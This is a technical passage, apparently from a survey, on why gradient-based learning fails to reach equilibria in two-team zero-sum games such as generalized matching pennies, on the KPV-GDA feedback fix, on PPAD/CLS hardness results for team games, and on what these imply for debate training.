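The extragradient method takes a trial step, calculates the gradient at the new point, then returns to the old point and uses that gradient for the real step. Each player therefore responds to where its opponent is heading. In matching pennies, each full step multiplies the squared distance $a^2 + b^2$ by $1 - 16\eta^2 + 256\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any step size $\eta$ under $1/4$. At $\eta = 0.05$, the squared distance shrinks by almost 4% per step.

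Optimistic gradient descent-ascent gets a similar effect without a trial step by predicting the next gradient as twice the current one minus the previous one. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the same prediction in its multiplicative rule. According to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), the optimistic gradient and extragradient methods both guarantee last-iterate convergence in two-player zero-sum games. Extragradient's last iterate approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, slower than the $1/T$ rate for averaged iterates.

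*Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which it calls optimistic exponential weights. It shows that scaling the method's predictive correction down to half strength or less makes equilibria in which every action has positive probability unstable in zero-sum games.

Hadiji and Sachs also let the two players use different step sizes, $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, and find that the product $\eta_x\eta_y$ determines stability. If this product times the square of the largest payoff is at most $1/6$, and the learning rule has finitely many resting points, play converges to a Nash equilibrium from any start that gives every action some probability. In matching pennies, for example, one player could use a step of 0.01 and the other a step of 16. With equal steps, the condition allows steps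 up to about 0.4, while an earlier guarantee they cite allows only 1/16. In their experiments, play converges at still larger steps.

### The outward push from teammates

Recall that in generalized matching pennies, team A's payoff in terms of the four players' deviations from one half is

$$f = (a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2) + 2\omega(a_1a_2 - b_1b_2).$$

The first member of team A changes its probability at the rate $b_1 + b_2 + 2\omega a_2$, and the other three players have similar rates. Adding up the rates within each team, and writing $s = a_1 + a_2$ and $t = b_1 + b_2$, gives

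$$s' = 2\omega s + 2t, \qquad t' = -2s + 2\omega t.$$

The terms $2t$ and $-2s$ come from the contest between the teams, and alone they would produce the same circling as in the two-player game. The terms $2\omega s$ and $2\omega t$ come from the reward for agreement. If one member leans towards heads, its partner can match it more often by leaning the same way, which gives the first member a reason to lean further. The squared distance $s^2 + t^2$ therefore grows at the rate $4\omega(s^2+t^2)$. A full turn takes $\pi$ units of time, during which the distance grows by a factor of $e^{2\pi\omega}$, which is about 23 for $\omega = 0.5$ and 1.4 for $\omega = 0.05$.

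In a linear system, the real part of an eigenvalue is the rate of growth and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. The eigenvalues for $s$ and $t$ are $2\omega \pm 2i$, so both teams spiral away from the equilibrium. The difference between two teammates, $a_1 - a_2$ or $b_1 - b_2$, has the eigenvalue $-2\omega$, so it shrinks toward zero and the teammates become more alike.

Some starting points lead to the equilibrium. For example, if one member of each team begins at 60% heads and the other at 40%, then $s$ and $t$ start at zero and stay there, and all the players converge to 50%. But these starting points form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, so a random start has probability zero of landing on it, and even a tiny disturbance would push the players off it.

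Because $f$ contains only products of two deviations, these equations hold exactly until some player reaches a probability of 0 or 1. After that, the teams keep chasing each other near the edges of the strategy space. When both members of A always show heads, B's members move towards tails, A's members follow, and B's members then return to heads. If training stops while A's members always show heads, gradient learning has coordinated them well but made them easy to exploit. A team trained against them can win 1 per round, whereas A would have lost at most $\omega/2$ with fair coins.

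### Weak stability

Kalogiannis and colleagues use a condition called weak stability to describe the source of the problem. An equilibrium is weakly stable if forcing one randomizing player to use just one of the actions it was mixing leaves all that player's teammates indifferent among the actions they were mixing, whichever player and action we choose. Every pure equilibrium meets this condition because nobody randomizes, and so does every equilibrium between two single players, since neither has a teammate.

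Generalized matching pennies fails the test. If one member of team A must always show heads while team B keeps flipping fair coins, the other member earns the team $\omega/2$ by showing heads and $-\omega/2$ by showing tails, and so is no longer indifferent.

Kalogiannis and colleagues' general theorem covers equilibria in which every player gives every action positive probability. If such an equilibrium is not weakly stable, the set of starting points from which gradient descent-ascent converges to it has measure zero, so a random start has probability zero of being in that set. The theorem requires a step size below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another. In almost every game, mixed equilibria are not weakly stable, in the sense that adding a little random noise to all payoffs destroys weak stability.

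One reason for the instability is that a player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. No player's deviation directly speeds up or slows down its own movement, so the eigenvalues at a fully mixed equilibrium add up to zero. In generalized matching pennies they are $2\omega \pm 2i$ and $-2\omega$ twice. A sum of zero means that if any direction contracts, another must expand. If none contracts, all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and discrete steps still drift outwards as in the two-player game. (In the borderline case where all the eigenvalues are exactly zero, this argument doesn't settle the matter.)

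So and Ma (2025) explain in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* that changing the step sizes of individual players doesn't help. The eigenvalues still add up to zero after any positive rescaling of the players' steps, so plain gradient play can't contract in every direction. At best, the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary under every rescaling, a property So and Ma call uniform stability.

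In a two-team game, uniform stability of a fully mixed equilibrium amounts to weak stability. When team B's steps are so small that B hardly moves, A's members are all climbing the same fixed payoff. If the equilibrium isn't weakly stable, some joint change by A's members raises that payoff, and gradient steps move them away from the equilibrium in that direction. At a weakly stable equilibrium, the interaction between teammates vanishes and only the interaction between the teams remains, which produces circling. Different learning speeds for the two teams therefore can't make gradient descent-ascent converge to the equilibrium in generalized matching pennies.

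So and Ma also connect stability with what players could achieve together. They compare each player's payoff at a nearby point with what it would get by returning alone to its equilibrium strategy. If an equilibrium and all points around it are uniformly stable, there is no nearby point where every player strictly prefers staying to returning alone. Generalized matching pennies has points where all four players prefer to stay. With $\omega = 0.5$, suppose the members of A show heads 60% of the time and those of B 48% of the time. Any member of A that went back to a fair coin would lower its team's payoff by 0.006, and any member of B that did so would lower its team's payoff by 0.0044.

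### Where the four standard methods fail

Since prediction cures the drift in two-player games, one might expect it to work for teams as well. Kalogiannis and colleagues show that it often doesn't. For generalized matching pennies with $0 < \omega < 1$, they prove that each of four methods settles down only from a set of starts of measure zero, provided that the step size stays within these limits:

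| Method | Step sizes the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | below $1/4$ |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent | below both $\omega$ and $1/8$ |
| Extragradient | below $\omega/2$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | below both $1/4$ and $\omega/2$ |

For plain gradient descent-ascent and the two gradient methods with prediction, every resting point is a Nash equilibrium, so showing that the only equilibrium repels is enough to rule out convergence. Optimistic multiplicative weights can also rest at pure strategies that aren't equilibria, because an action with probability zero stays at zero. Kalogiannis and colleagues rule out convergence to these points separately. If the method settled at one, no player could gain much by switching to another action, but at every pure profile of this game some player can.

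The limits on the step size matter. For an eigenvalue $\rho$, one extragradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the corresponding deviation by $1 + \eta\rho + \eta^2\rho^2$. When $\omega = 0.5$, a step of $\eta = 0.2$ is below the limit of 0.25. With $\rho = 1 + 2i$, the multiplier is then $1.08 + 0.56i$, which has magnitude 1.22, so the teams' distance from equilibrium grows by 22% per step.

If the step stays at 0.2 but $\omega$ drops to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.025 and the theorem no longer applies. The multiplier is about $0.86 + 0.42i$, with a size of 0.96, and the differences between teammates are multiplied by 0.98 at each step. Extragradient therefore converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent does too.

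Kalogiannis and colleagues remark that the failures aren't due to bad parameter choices. This is true of plain gradient descent-ascent, which multiplies the distance from equilibrium by more than 1 at any step size. For extragradient, whether it is true depends on $\omega$. At $\omega = 0.05$, the formula above gives local convergence for steps between about 0.052 and 0.44, so a step of 0.03 still fails, even though the theorem doesn't cover that case. Extragradient's prediction step adds damping of order $\eta^2$, while the push from teammates is of order $\eta\omega$, so the push always exceeds the damping when steps are very small. Larger steps can reverse this only when the push is weak. Once $\omega$ exceeds about 0.14, no step size makes extragradient converge locally.

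Gradient methods find equilibrium more easily in some other team games. Kalogiannis and colleagues also trained a small generative adversarial network, in which generators produce artificial data and discriminators are trained to distinguish it from real data. The real data came from two bell-shaped clusters of unequal weight. One generator learned the clusters' position and another their relative weight, while two discriminators measured different features of the samples. Gradient descent-ascent failed to find the equilibrium, but the optimistic gradient and extragradient methods did.

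Kalogiannis and colleagues then compared one large generator and one large discriminator with teams of eight small generators and eight small discriminators, on data with eight clusters. The teams learned the distribution in about 3,000 iterations, while the single large networks missed some of the clusters. The researchers attribute the difference to the wider range of distributions that several networks can represent. The comparison measures sample quality on a synthetic dataset and doesn't establish that the players reached an equilibrium.

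### Averages that settle in the wrong place

In generalized matching pennies, a path that treats heads and tails alike spends as much time on one side of the equilibrium as on the other, so each player's average is one half, the equilibrium value. This can make averaging look like a solution, so Kalogiannis and colleagues removed the symmetry. They set $\omega = 1/2$ and doubled the stake, from 1 to 2, whenever team A agrees on heads and team B also agrees. Solving the players' indifference conditions for the new game gives an equilibrium at which A's members show heads about 42% of the time and B's about 53%.

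In their experiments on this game, the averages of all four methods settled at points that weren't Nash equilibria. Low regret guarantees only that the record of the players' joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Averaging each player's strategy separately loses the coordination between teammates in that record, as it did for the partners who alternated between heads and tails. The experiments cover only one game, but that is enough to show that averages can settle without reaching an equilibrium between teams.

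Two-player games have a milder version of the problem, in which the averages approach equilibrium but never stop moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games with many equilibria. Suppose the first player wins 1 if two coins match and 0 otherwise, but the second player has a third option that always gives the first player 1/4. The second player's best strategy is to always take that option, and the first player can guarantee 1/4 by showing heads with any probability from 25% to 75%.

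Fictitious play, in which players respond to how often the opponent has played each action, brings the first player's frequency of heads towards this range. Moon proves that if the player starts with no prior beliefs, the frequency never settles on a single value, however the player breaks ties. The theorem holds whenever a player's optimal strategies fill a region of positive size and all of them give every action a positive probability.

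*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction for the last iterate. If exploitability, the sum of what both players could gain from best replies, tends to zero, play approaches the set of equilibria but may keep moving within or around it. Continued movement is therefore a poor test of failure when a game has many equilibria, and exploitability is a better one. Generalized matching pennies has a single equilibrium, so the strategies can approach it only if their movement shrinks to zero.

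### Stabilizing the equilibrium with feedback

Kalogiannis and colleagues propose a method that does converge near the equilibrium, which they call KPV-GDA. It adds a slowly moving estimate of the resting point to gradient descent-ascent. Let $z$ be the list of all players' strategies, $F(z)$ their gradient directions and $\theta$ the estimate. In its simplest form the method repeats

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,[F(z) + k(z - \theta)], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta p\,(z - \theta),$$

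and moves any invalid probability back into the allowed range. The number $k$ is negative, so the feedback pulls the strategies towards the estimate, while the small positive number $p$ lets the estimate follow the strategies. At a resting point $z$ equals $\theta$ and the feedback is zero. The method therefore has the same resting points as gradient descent-ascent, and nobody has to know in advance where they are. Each player can keep its own part of the estimate, so the players need not communicate.

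The pull has to be stronger than the outward push, but not too strong. For every eigenvalue $\rho$ of the original dynamics with a positive real part, the condition is

$$\operatorname{Re}(\rho) < -k < \frac{|\rho|^2}{\operatorname{Re}(\rho)}.$$

If some $k$ satisfies this for all such eigenvalues, and no eigenvalue is zero, the method converges locally for small enough $p$ and $\eta$. In generalized matching pennies the condition becomes $2\omega < -k < 2\omega + 2/\omega$, so a suitable $k$ always exists. With $\omega = 1/2$, $k$ must lie between $-5$ and $-1$.

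The upper limit exists because the estimate moves. With $\omega = 1/2$ and $k = -3$, if the estimate is held still at some distance from the equilibrium, the strategies settle at almost the same distance, but the contest between the teams turns them by 45 degrees around the equilibrium. When the estimate then moves towards the strategies, it cuts across the circle around the equilibrium and gets closer to it. Without rotation, the strategies would settle further out in the same direction, and the estimate would follow them outwards. A stronger pull reduces the rotation, and beyond the upper limit the rotation is too small to bring the estimate inwards.

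In Kalogiannis and colleagues' experiment with $\omega = 1/2$, the method reached the equilibrium using $k = -1.1$ and $p = 0.3$. These values work only if the step size is below about 0.047, a limit that follows from the eigenvalues of the combined system.

The condition fails if some eigenvalue is real and positive, because the two limits on $-k$ are then equal. This happens when two partners have no opponents and win 1 if their coins match. When both play fair coins, the eigenvalues are 2 and $-2$, and no value of $k$ makes the partners converge to that equilibrium. This doesn't hurt them, because they earn more if both always show heads.

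Kalogiannis and colleagues also prove a broader result in which matrices $K$ and $P$ replace the numbers $k$ and $p$. Suitable matrices exist for any Nash equilibrium where the gradient dynamics have no zero eigenvalue, whatever the step size. But choosing them may require already knowing the equilibrium, and the resulting rule may have to combine information from different players. Kalogiannis and colleagues concede that this version is not generally useful in practice.

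Both results are local because the proofs replace the game with its linear approximation at the equilibrium. They don't establish how close the players must start or what happens if they start further away. Even the simple version needs a value of $k$ that suits the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, which the players may have no way to find out.

Work on similar feedback rules suggests that no single setting works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give each player an internal memory that responds to changes in its payoffs and has no effect once they are constant. They prove that for any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some rule of this kind makes play converge to it from nearby starting points, if a regularity condition like the one on eigenvalues holds. The players need not know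 each other's payoffs, and the rule still works if the game changes slightly.

However, Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games in which any rule that learns one game's mixed equilibrium can't learn the other's. Their earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), shows that any such rule based on gradient steps becomes unstable in some game that rewards players for choosing differently from each other. A rule can learn some mixed equilibria only if its internal memory is unstable. Toonsi and Shamma connect stable memory with a basic requirement that a learner should end up playing a best reply when its payoffs stop changing. A rule designed to reach one of these equilibria may therefore fail to find a best reply to an opponent that has stopped learning.

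## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium between two teams

The learning rules described so far either fail in generalized matching pennies or need settings that suit the particular game. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any rule can quickly find an equilibrium in every game between two teams, because such a rule would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

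### Problems that always have a solution

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the only question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists classify such problems by the argument that proves a solution exists.

PPAD is the class of problems that one can efficiently translate into the following search. In a network of one-way streets, every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another junction where a line starts or ends. Such a junction must exist because the given line has to end somewhere. The search is hard when the network has $2^N$ junctions and is described only by a short program that computes the neighbours of any junction. Following the line may then take exponentially many steps.

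*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) explains the class CLS as the same search, except that every junction has an altitude and every street leads uphill. Climbing a fixed function by gradient steps is one such problem, with the function's value as the altitude. CLS problems are PPAD problems with this extra information, so they are no harder than PPAD problems in general.

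A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

A learning rule is an algorithm, since one can simulate all the players on a computer and read off their final strategies. So if finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, no learning rule can find one in polynomial time in every game, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This limit applies to gradient methods and also to rules that let the players remember the whole history, exchange messages, or follow a central trainer that knows every payoff. A rule may still converge eventually in every game, or quickly in many of them.

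### The picture by team size

These results concern approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. Exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) construct a two-against-one game with two actions per player and simple fractions as payoffs. In its only equilibrium, one player chooses its first action with probability $(3-\sqrt{3})/6$, or about 21%.

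How hard the problem is depends on the size of both teams:

| Players | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium | Error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | None (exact) |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Inverse polynomial |

Reaching an exponentially small error, such as $2^{-n}$ in a game of size $n$, requires computing about $n$ binary digits correctly. An inverse-polynomial error, such as $1/n^2$, requires much less precision.

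A team facing a single adversary can find an equilibrium by looking for a local maximum of its guarantee, the payoff it gets even if the adversary responds as well as possible, because every such maximum is the team's part of some Nash equilibrium. The problem is hard only when the error must be exponentially small, and efficient algorithms exist for larger errors. Hollender and colleagues proved that the problem is CLS-complete for a team facing several adversaries who don't affect one another, in games where the payoff is a sum of terms for pairs of players.

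If the opposing side also has more than one player, a comparable potential function probably doesn't exist. Such a function would put the problem of computing an equilibrium in CLS. Since the problem is PPAD-complete, CLS and PPAD would then be equal, which is thought unlikely.

The difficulty arises because teammates randomize independently. If teammates share random coin flips that the other team can't see, and all players move at once, linear programming solves a two-against-two game in polynomial time.

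### Forcing two teammates to play alike

Two players with a common payoff and no adversary can find an equilibrium by looking up the largest entry in their payoff table. Finding one becomes CLS-complete if the table is symmetric and both players must use the same mixed strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) turn this problem into a two-against-one game by adding an adversary who profits whenever the two strategies differ.

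For each action, the adversary can bet that the first teammate plays it more often than the second, or the reverse. The payoff of a bet is $s/\varepsilon$ times the difference in probability, where $s$ is a fixed amount. The adversary also has a safe option whose payoff is always $s$.

Suppose the teammates' probabilities of some action differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The adversary's best bet then yields more than $2s$, so the adversary almost never takes the safe option. But either teammate could reduce the value of every bet to zero by copying its partner, so this can't be an equilibrium, and at any equilibrium the teammates must play nearly the same strategy. The adversary then almost always takes the safe option and barely disturbs the teammates' original game. An efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in two-against-one games would therefore also solve the CLS-complete problem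 efficiently.

The same paper shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether all approximate equilibria of such a game lie close together or two of them lie far apart. A developer who has trained a team to one equilibrium therefore has no efficient general way to check whether another run could end at a very different one.

### Turning a circuit into four players

Anagnostides and colleagues settled the case of two players against two in June 2026. Their proof starts from the PPAD-complete problem of assigning 0, 1 or "undetermined" to every node of a circuit with loops so that all the gates are satisfied. Each node is the output of a gate. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it, and if the input is undetermined, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

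In games that aren't zero-sum, hardness proofs often make one player imitate another. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, point out that this fails in a zero-sum game, because if one side gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. They instead encode each node's value in the distance between two lists of numbers, $x$, controlled by the minimizing side, and $y$, controlled by the maximizing side. The value is 1 if the lists are far apart and 0 if they are close together.

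The lists are hard to keep apart when a node should be 1. Bernasconi and Castiglioni need payoffs of a certain form, and a fixed-point argument shows that every such payoff has an equilibrium at which the lists coincide. Since they can't remove these unwanted equilibria, they make them hard to find. They build into the payoff a second PPAD-complete problem, a system of linear conditions called a variational inequality, so that any unwanted equilibrium gives a solution to it. Every equilibrium therefore solves either the circuit or the second problem.

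Anagnostides and colleagues adapt this construction to team games. A player's payoff must be linear in its own probabilities, so they cannot use the squared distance $(x-y)^2$. Instead, they give each side a duplicate of its numbers, $x'$ and $y'$, controlled by other players, and use $(x-y)(x'-y')$. A copy gadget keeps each duplicate close to its original, using the same kind of bets as in the two-against-one game.

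For each NOR gate, a player on the maximizing side chooses among three actions. Two correspond to the gate's inputs, and each brings a large gain if its input is 1 and a large loss if its input is 0. The third has a small payoff and turns on the output node. If both inputs are 0, the player takes the third action and the output becomes 1. If either input is 1, the player takes an action with a large gain instead, and the output stays at 0.

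A PURIFY gate uses two choices with different thresholds. An undetermined input can't be close to both thresholds, so at least one output is definite.

A gate that takes a node as input also changes the incentives of the players who control that node. The construction therefore repeats each node's variables many times, with a different correction term in each copy. In some copies the correction nearly cancels the change in incentives, and these copies are enough to give the node its proper value.

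### Removing the cubic terms

At this stage, some payoff terms multiply the choices of three players on the same side, so that side would need at least three members. To get down to two, Anagnostides and colleagues rewrite each triple product as a combination of cubes:

$$6xyz = (x+y+z)^3 - (x+y)^3 - (x+z)^3 - (y+z)^3 + x^3 + y^3 + z^3.$$

The next step replaces each cube with tangent lines. After rescaling, each cube has the form $t^3$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. This curve bends upwards, so at every point it equals the highest of its tangent lines. A new maximizing player chooses from a fine grid of tangents, and at equilibrium it picks one that touches the curve near $t$. The payoff multiplies this choice by a linear expression in the old variables, which leaves only products of two variables. For cubes with a minus sign, the new player is a minimizer.

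The substitution works because equilibrium depends only on the rates at which payoffs change. The chosen tangent has nearly the same slope as the curve, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game gives an approximate equilibrium of the old one.

In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) give a similar proof, which they found independently. They explain that no simple exact conversion could work because problems with products of at most two variables always have a rational solution, while those with products of three may have only irrational ones.

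In the last step, Anagnostides and colleagues replace the game's many small players with four large ones, two on each side. Each large player names a small player on its side and an action for it. The probabilities of these choices encode the strategies of all the small players. Further bets keep the two large players on each side consistent with each other.

A large player could still neglect some of the small players. A hide-and-seek game prevents this by rewarding an opponent for guessing which small player a large player will name, so the large player has to name them all about equally often. An approximate equilibrium among the four large players then translates back, step by step, into a solution to the circuit or the second problem.

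### What the other 2026 results add

Min-max optimization is the problem of finding a stationary point of a function that one side tries to make small and the other tries to make large. A hardness proof from 2021 relied on constraints that linked the two sides' choices, but in a game each player chooses freely from its own actions. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved hardness without linked constraints, but their functions came from circuits, so the hardness might have been due to the complexity of the functions.

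Two independent proofs show that computing an equilibrium is hard even for quadratic polynomials. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that it remains hard even if each variable appears in at most three terms. Their result also covers games with many players who have only two actions each.

Generalized matching pennies has the same algebraic form as these hard games, since its payoff contains only products of two deviations, but it is easy to solve because it is small. When each team has two players, computing an equilibrium becomes hard only as the number of actions grows.

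All of these proofs assume that PPAD has no fast algorithms. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound without this assumption. The bound applies to algorithms that learn about the function only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, they need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even when the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is inverse-polynomial and computation between queries is unlimited. For minimizing a single function, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough.

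This bound doesn't apply to a two-against-two game with an explicit payoff table, because an algorithm could learn the whole table with a polynomial number of queries and then, given unlimited computation, find an equilibrium. The bound is more relevant to training neural networks, where the trainer observes losses and gradients but has no payoff table.

The problem can be hard even with one player per side if the payoffs are curved. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that finding a stationary point is CLS-hard when each side controls a single number. Deterministic algorithms that can only query the payoff function need at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries. The one-against-one case in the table above is easy because players mix over a list of actions, which makes payoffs linear in each player's probabilities. A neural network's payoff is generally not linear in its weights,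 so the easy case doesn't automatically cover two networks playing each other.

### When both sides run the same rule

In 2025, before the two-against-two case was settled, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a theorem about symmetric learning, in which both sides use the same learning rule. The theorem applies to symmetric contests, where swapping the two sides' strategies reverses the sign of the payoff, so $f(x,y) = -f(y,x)$.

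Suppose both sides start from the same strategy and update at the same time, using the same deterministic rule, which depends only on each side's own gradients. By symmetry, they receive equal gradients and make equal updates in the first round, and the same happens in every later round. So if they converge, it is to a point where both sides play the same strategy.

Finding such a point is PPAD-complete. To prove this, the authors take any symmetric two-player game, zero-sum or not, in which a player who mixes its actions according to $x$ against an identical opponent gets the payoffs $Rx$ from its various actions. They split the table $R$ into a symmetric part, $A = (R+R^\top)/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $C = (R-R^\top)/2$, and define

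$$f(x,y) = \tfrac12\, y^\top A y - \tfrac12\, x^\top A x + y^\top C x.$$

The second side maximizes $f$, and its gradient is $Ay + Cx$. If both sides play $x$, this gradient equals $(A+C)x = Rx$, and the first side's direction of improvement is the same. Each side therefore has the same incentives as in the original game, even though the new game is zero-sum. So training against an identical copy can be as hard as finding a symmetric equilibrium in a game with no zero-sum structure.

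The payoff in a team game cannot contain the squares in $f$, but a similar result holds for games with three players on each team. In that result, "symmetric" means that the two teams play the same way as each other, not that teammates do.

The theorem covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient, and the optimistic methods when both sides update simultaneously. It excludes alternating updates, different starting points, and random noise, any of which can make the two sides' strategies differ from each other. It therefore does not apply to training in which each side samples its own data. The theorem is also limited to polynomial time, the worst case, and an error of $1/n^c$.

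A rule that breaks the symmetry might find an equilibrium where the two sides play differently, but such an equilibrium need not exist. It is NP-hard to distinguish contests that have a clearly asymmetric approximate equilibrium from contests whose approximate equilibria are all nearly symmetric.

The 2026 theorem removes the symmetry condition for team games, so it applies to every efficient rule, whether or not both sides use the same one. It holds even when each team has only two players.

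### Worst cases and typical games

These theorems imply that every efficient rule fails on some games, but those games might look nothing like the ones that arise in practice. The construction by Anagnostides and colleagues needs $10^{16}$ repetitions for each node of the circuit when the second problem has ten variables. Bernasconi and colleagues partly answer this objection by using sparse games to show that limiting how many players interact doesn't make the problem easy. But a sparse game can still encode an artificial circuit, and none of these theorems covers games with randomly drawn payoffs.

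Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that their hardness result explains why Kalogiannis and colleagues saw standard methods fail, but it does so only in part. Gradient learning fails in generalized matching pennies because of the outward push from teammates, not because of computational hardness, since the game can be solved with a few lines of algebra. The hardness result does explain why no repair is likely to work quickly in every game.

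We therefore can't infer that debate training will converge quickly just because the debate is a two-team zero-sum game. An argument for convergence has to use some further property of debates, or developers have to test the result of each run.

Checking whether strategies form an equilibrium is much easier than finding one if a payoff table is available, because it only requires computing each player's best reply. Debaters choose among so many possible texts that nobody can list them, so finding a best reply is itself a training problem. Even with one debater on each side, an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of texts would be far too slow.

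Developers might also accept a fairly coarse equilibrium, such as one where no debater could raise its probability of winning by more than one percentage point on its own. The theorem for two against two doesn't cover this case, because it concerns an error $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as the game grows. It rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game, $n$, and $1/\varepsilon$. An algorithm could still be polynomial in $n$ for each fixed $\varepsilon$, with an exponent that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but it might still be too slow to use. If its running time were $n^{1/\varepsilon}$, an error of 0.01 would take $n^{100}$ steps.

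Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, in games without team structure, even finding an equilibrium to within a small constant error takes more than polynomial time. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that the End-of-the-Line problem (given one dead end in a huge network, find another) takes nearly exponential time. In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues listed extending this result to team games with a fixed number of players as an open question.

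More is known about identical rules that start from the same strategy. Under the same assumption, Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2025 that finding a symmetric stationary point takes more than polynomial time even at a constant error. Their result is about symmetric min-max problems in general, including payoffs with squared terms like those in $f$, so it doesn't settle the question for team games.

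## Conditions under which learning in team games converges

The hardness results cover games with no structure beyond the division into two teams, so a proof of fast convergence has to assume something more. The most thoroughly studied assumption is that one team has only one player. Other guarantees, each with its own drawbacks, rely on a controller that chooses for the whole team, a reward for randomness, or a growing population of team strategies.

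### Descending on the worst case

For games with a single adversary, let $f(x,y)$ be the adversary's payoff, so that the team wants it to be low. If the adversary always gives its best reply, it gets

$$\phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y),$$

which depends only on the team's strategies, so the members are all descending on one fixed function.

In the algorithm that Anagnostides and colleagues published in 2023, the adversary repeatedly picks a best reply to the team's current strategies, and every team member then takes a small gradient step against that reply. In the unanimity game, a team of two scores 1 if its coins agree and the adversary's coin differs. If both members show heads 60% of the time, the adversary's best reply is heads. The team can now score only with two tails, so both members shift towards tails. Once their probability of heads falls below 50%, the adversary switches to tails and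 they shift back. The probability ends up hovering around 50%, at most about one step away.

The algorithm finds the adversary's equilibrium strategy with a linear program. It can't use the adversary's latest reply, because that reply shows one side with certainty and either member could exploit it. For a candidate strategy $y$, let $z_i$ be the lowest payoff that member $i$ could hold the adversary to by changing only its own strategy. The program finds the $y$ that maximizes the sum of the $z_i$. Suppose the team flips fair coins and the adversary shows heads with probability $q$. A member who always shows tails then scores $q/2$, and one who always shows heads scores $(1-q)/2$. The adversary minimizes the larger of these by choosing $q = 1/2$, which completes the equilibrium.

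To bound the running time, Anagnostides and colleagues track a smoothed version of the worst-case function,

$$\min_{x'} \left\{ \phi(x') + \ell \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 \right\},$$

where $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradient of $f$ can change. With steps of order $\varepsilon^2$, each round lowers this quantity by an amount of order $\varepsilon^4$ until no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ alone. The number of rounds is therefore at most a polynomial in the size of the game divided by $\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 16.

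The method may still stop at a bad equilibrium for the team, such as the one in which all three players show heads.

The result also covers games in which the members' rewards differ but a single function tracks what every player gains or loses by changing strategy alone. A length penalty meets this condition if it depends only on a member's own text and affects only that member's reward.

### Games with several states

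Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, extend the method to Markov games. In these games the players' actions also influence which state they face next, and each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma < 1$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, counted over all players, their algorithm runs for

$$T = \frac{512\, S^8 D^4 A^4}{\varepsilon^4 (1-\gamma)^{12}}$$

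rounds, where $D$ is at least 1 and depends on how unevenly play visits the states. For two states, three players with two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, this is about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ rounds. Actual runs may need far fewer, but the theorem says little about a training run of realistic length. It also guarantees only that some round produces a good strategy, which need not be the last one. Checking a few rounds chosen at random finds a good one with high probability.

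The bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. If a team has ten members with four actions each, the team contributes 40 to $A$, while a single player choosing for all ten would have about a million joint actions.

In this version, the linear program needs the full rules of the game. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes that requirement, so each player needs to see only the state and its own reward. Its method subtracts a penalty $\frac{\nu}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$ from the adversary's payoff, where $\lambda$ lists how often the adversary takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

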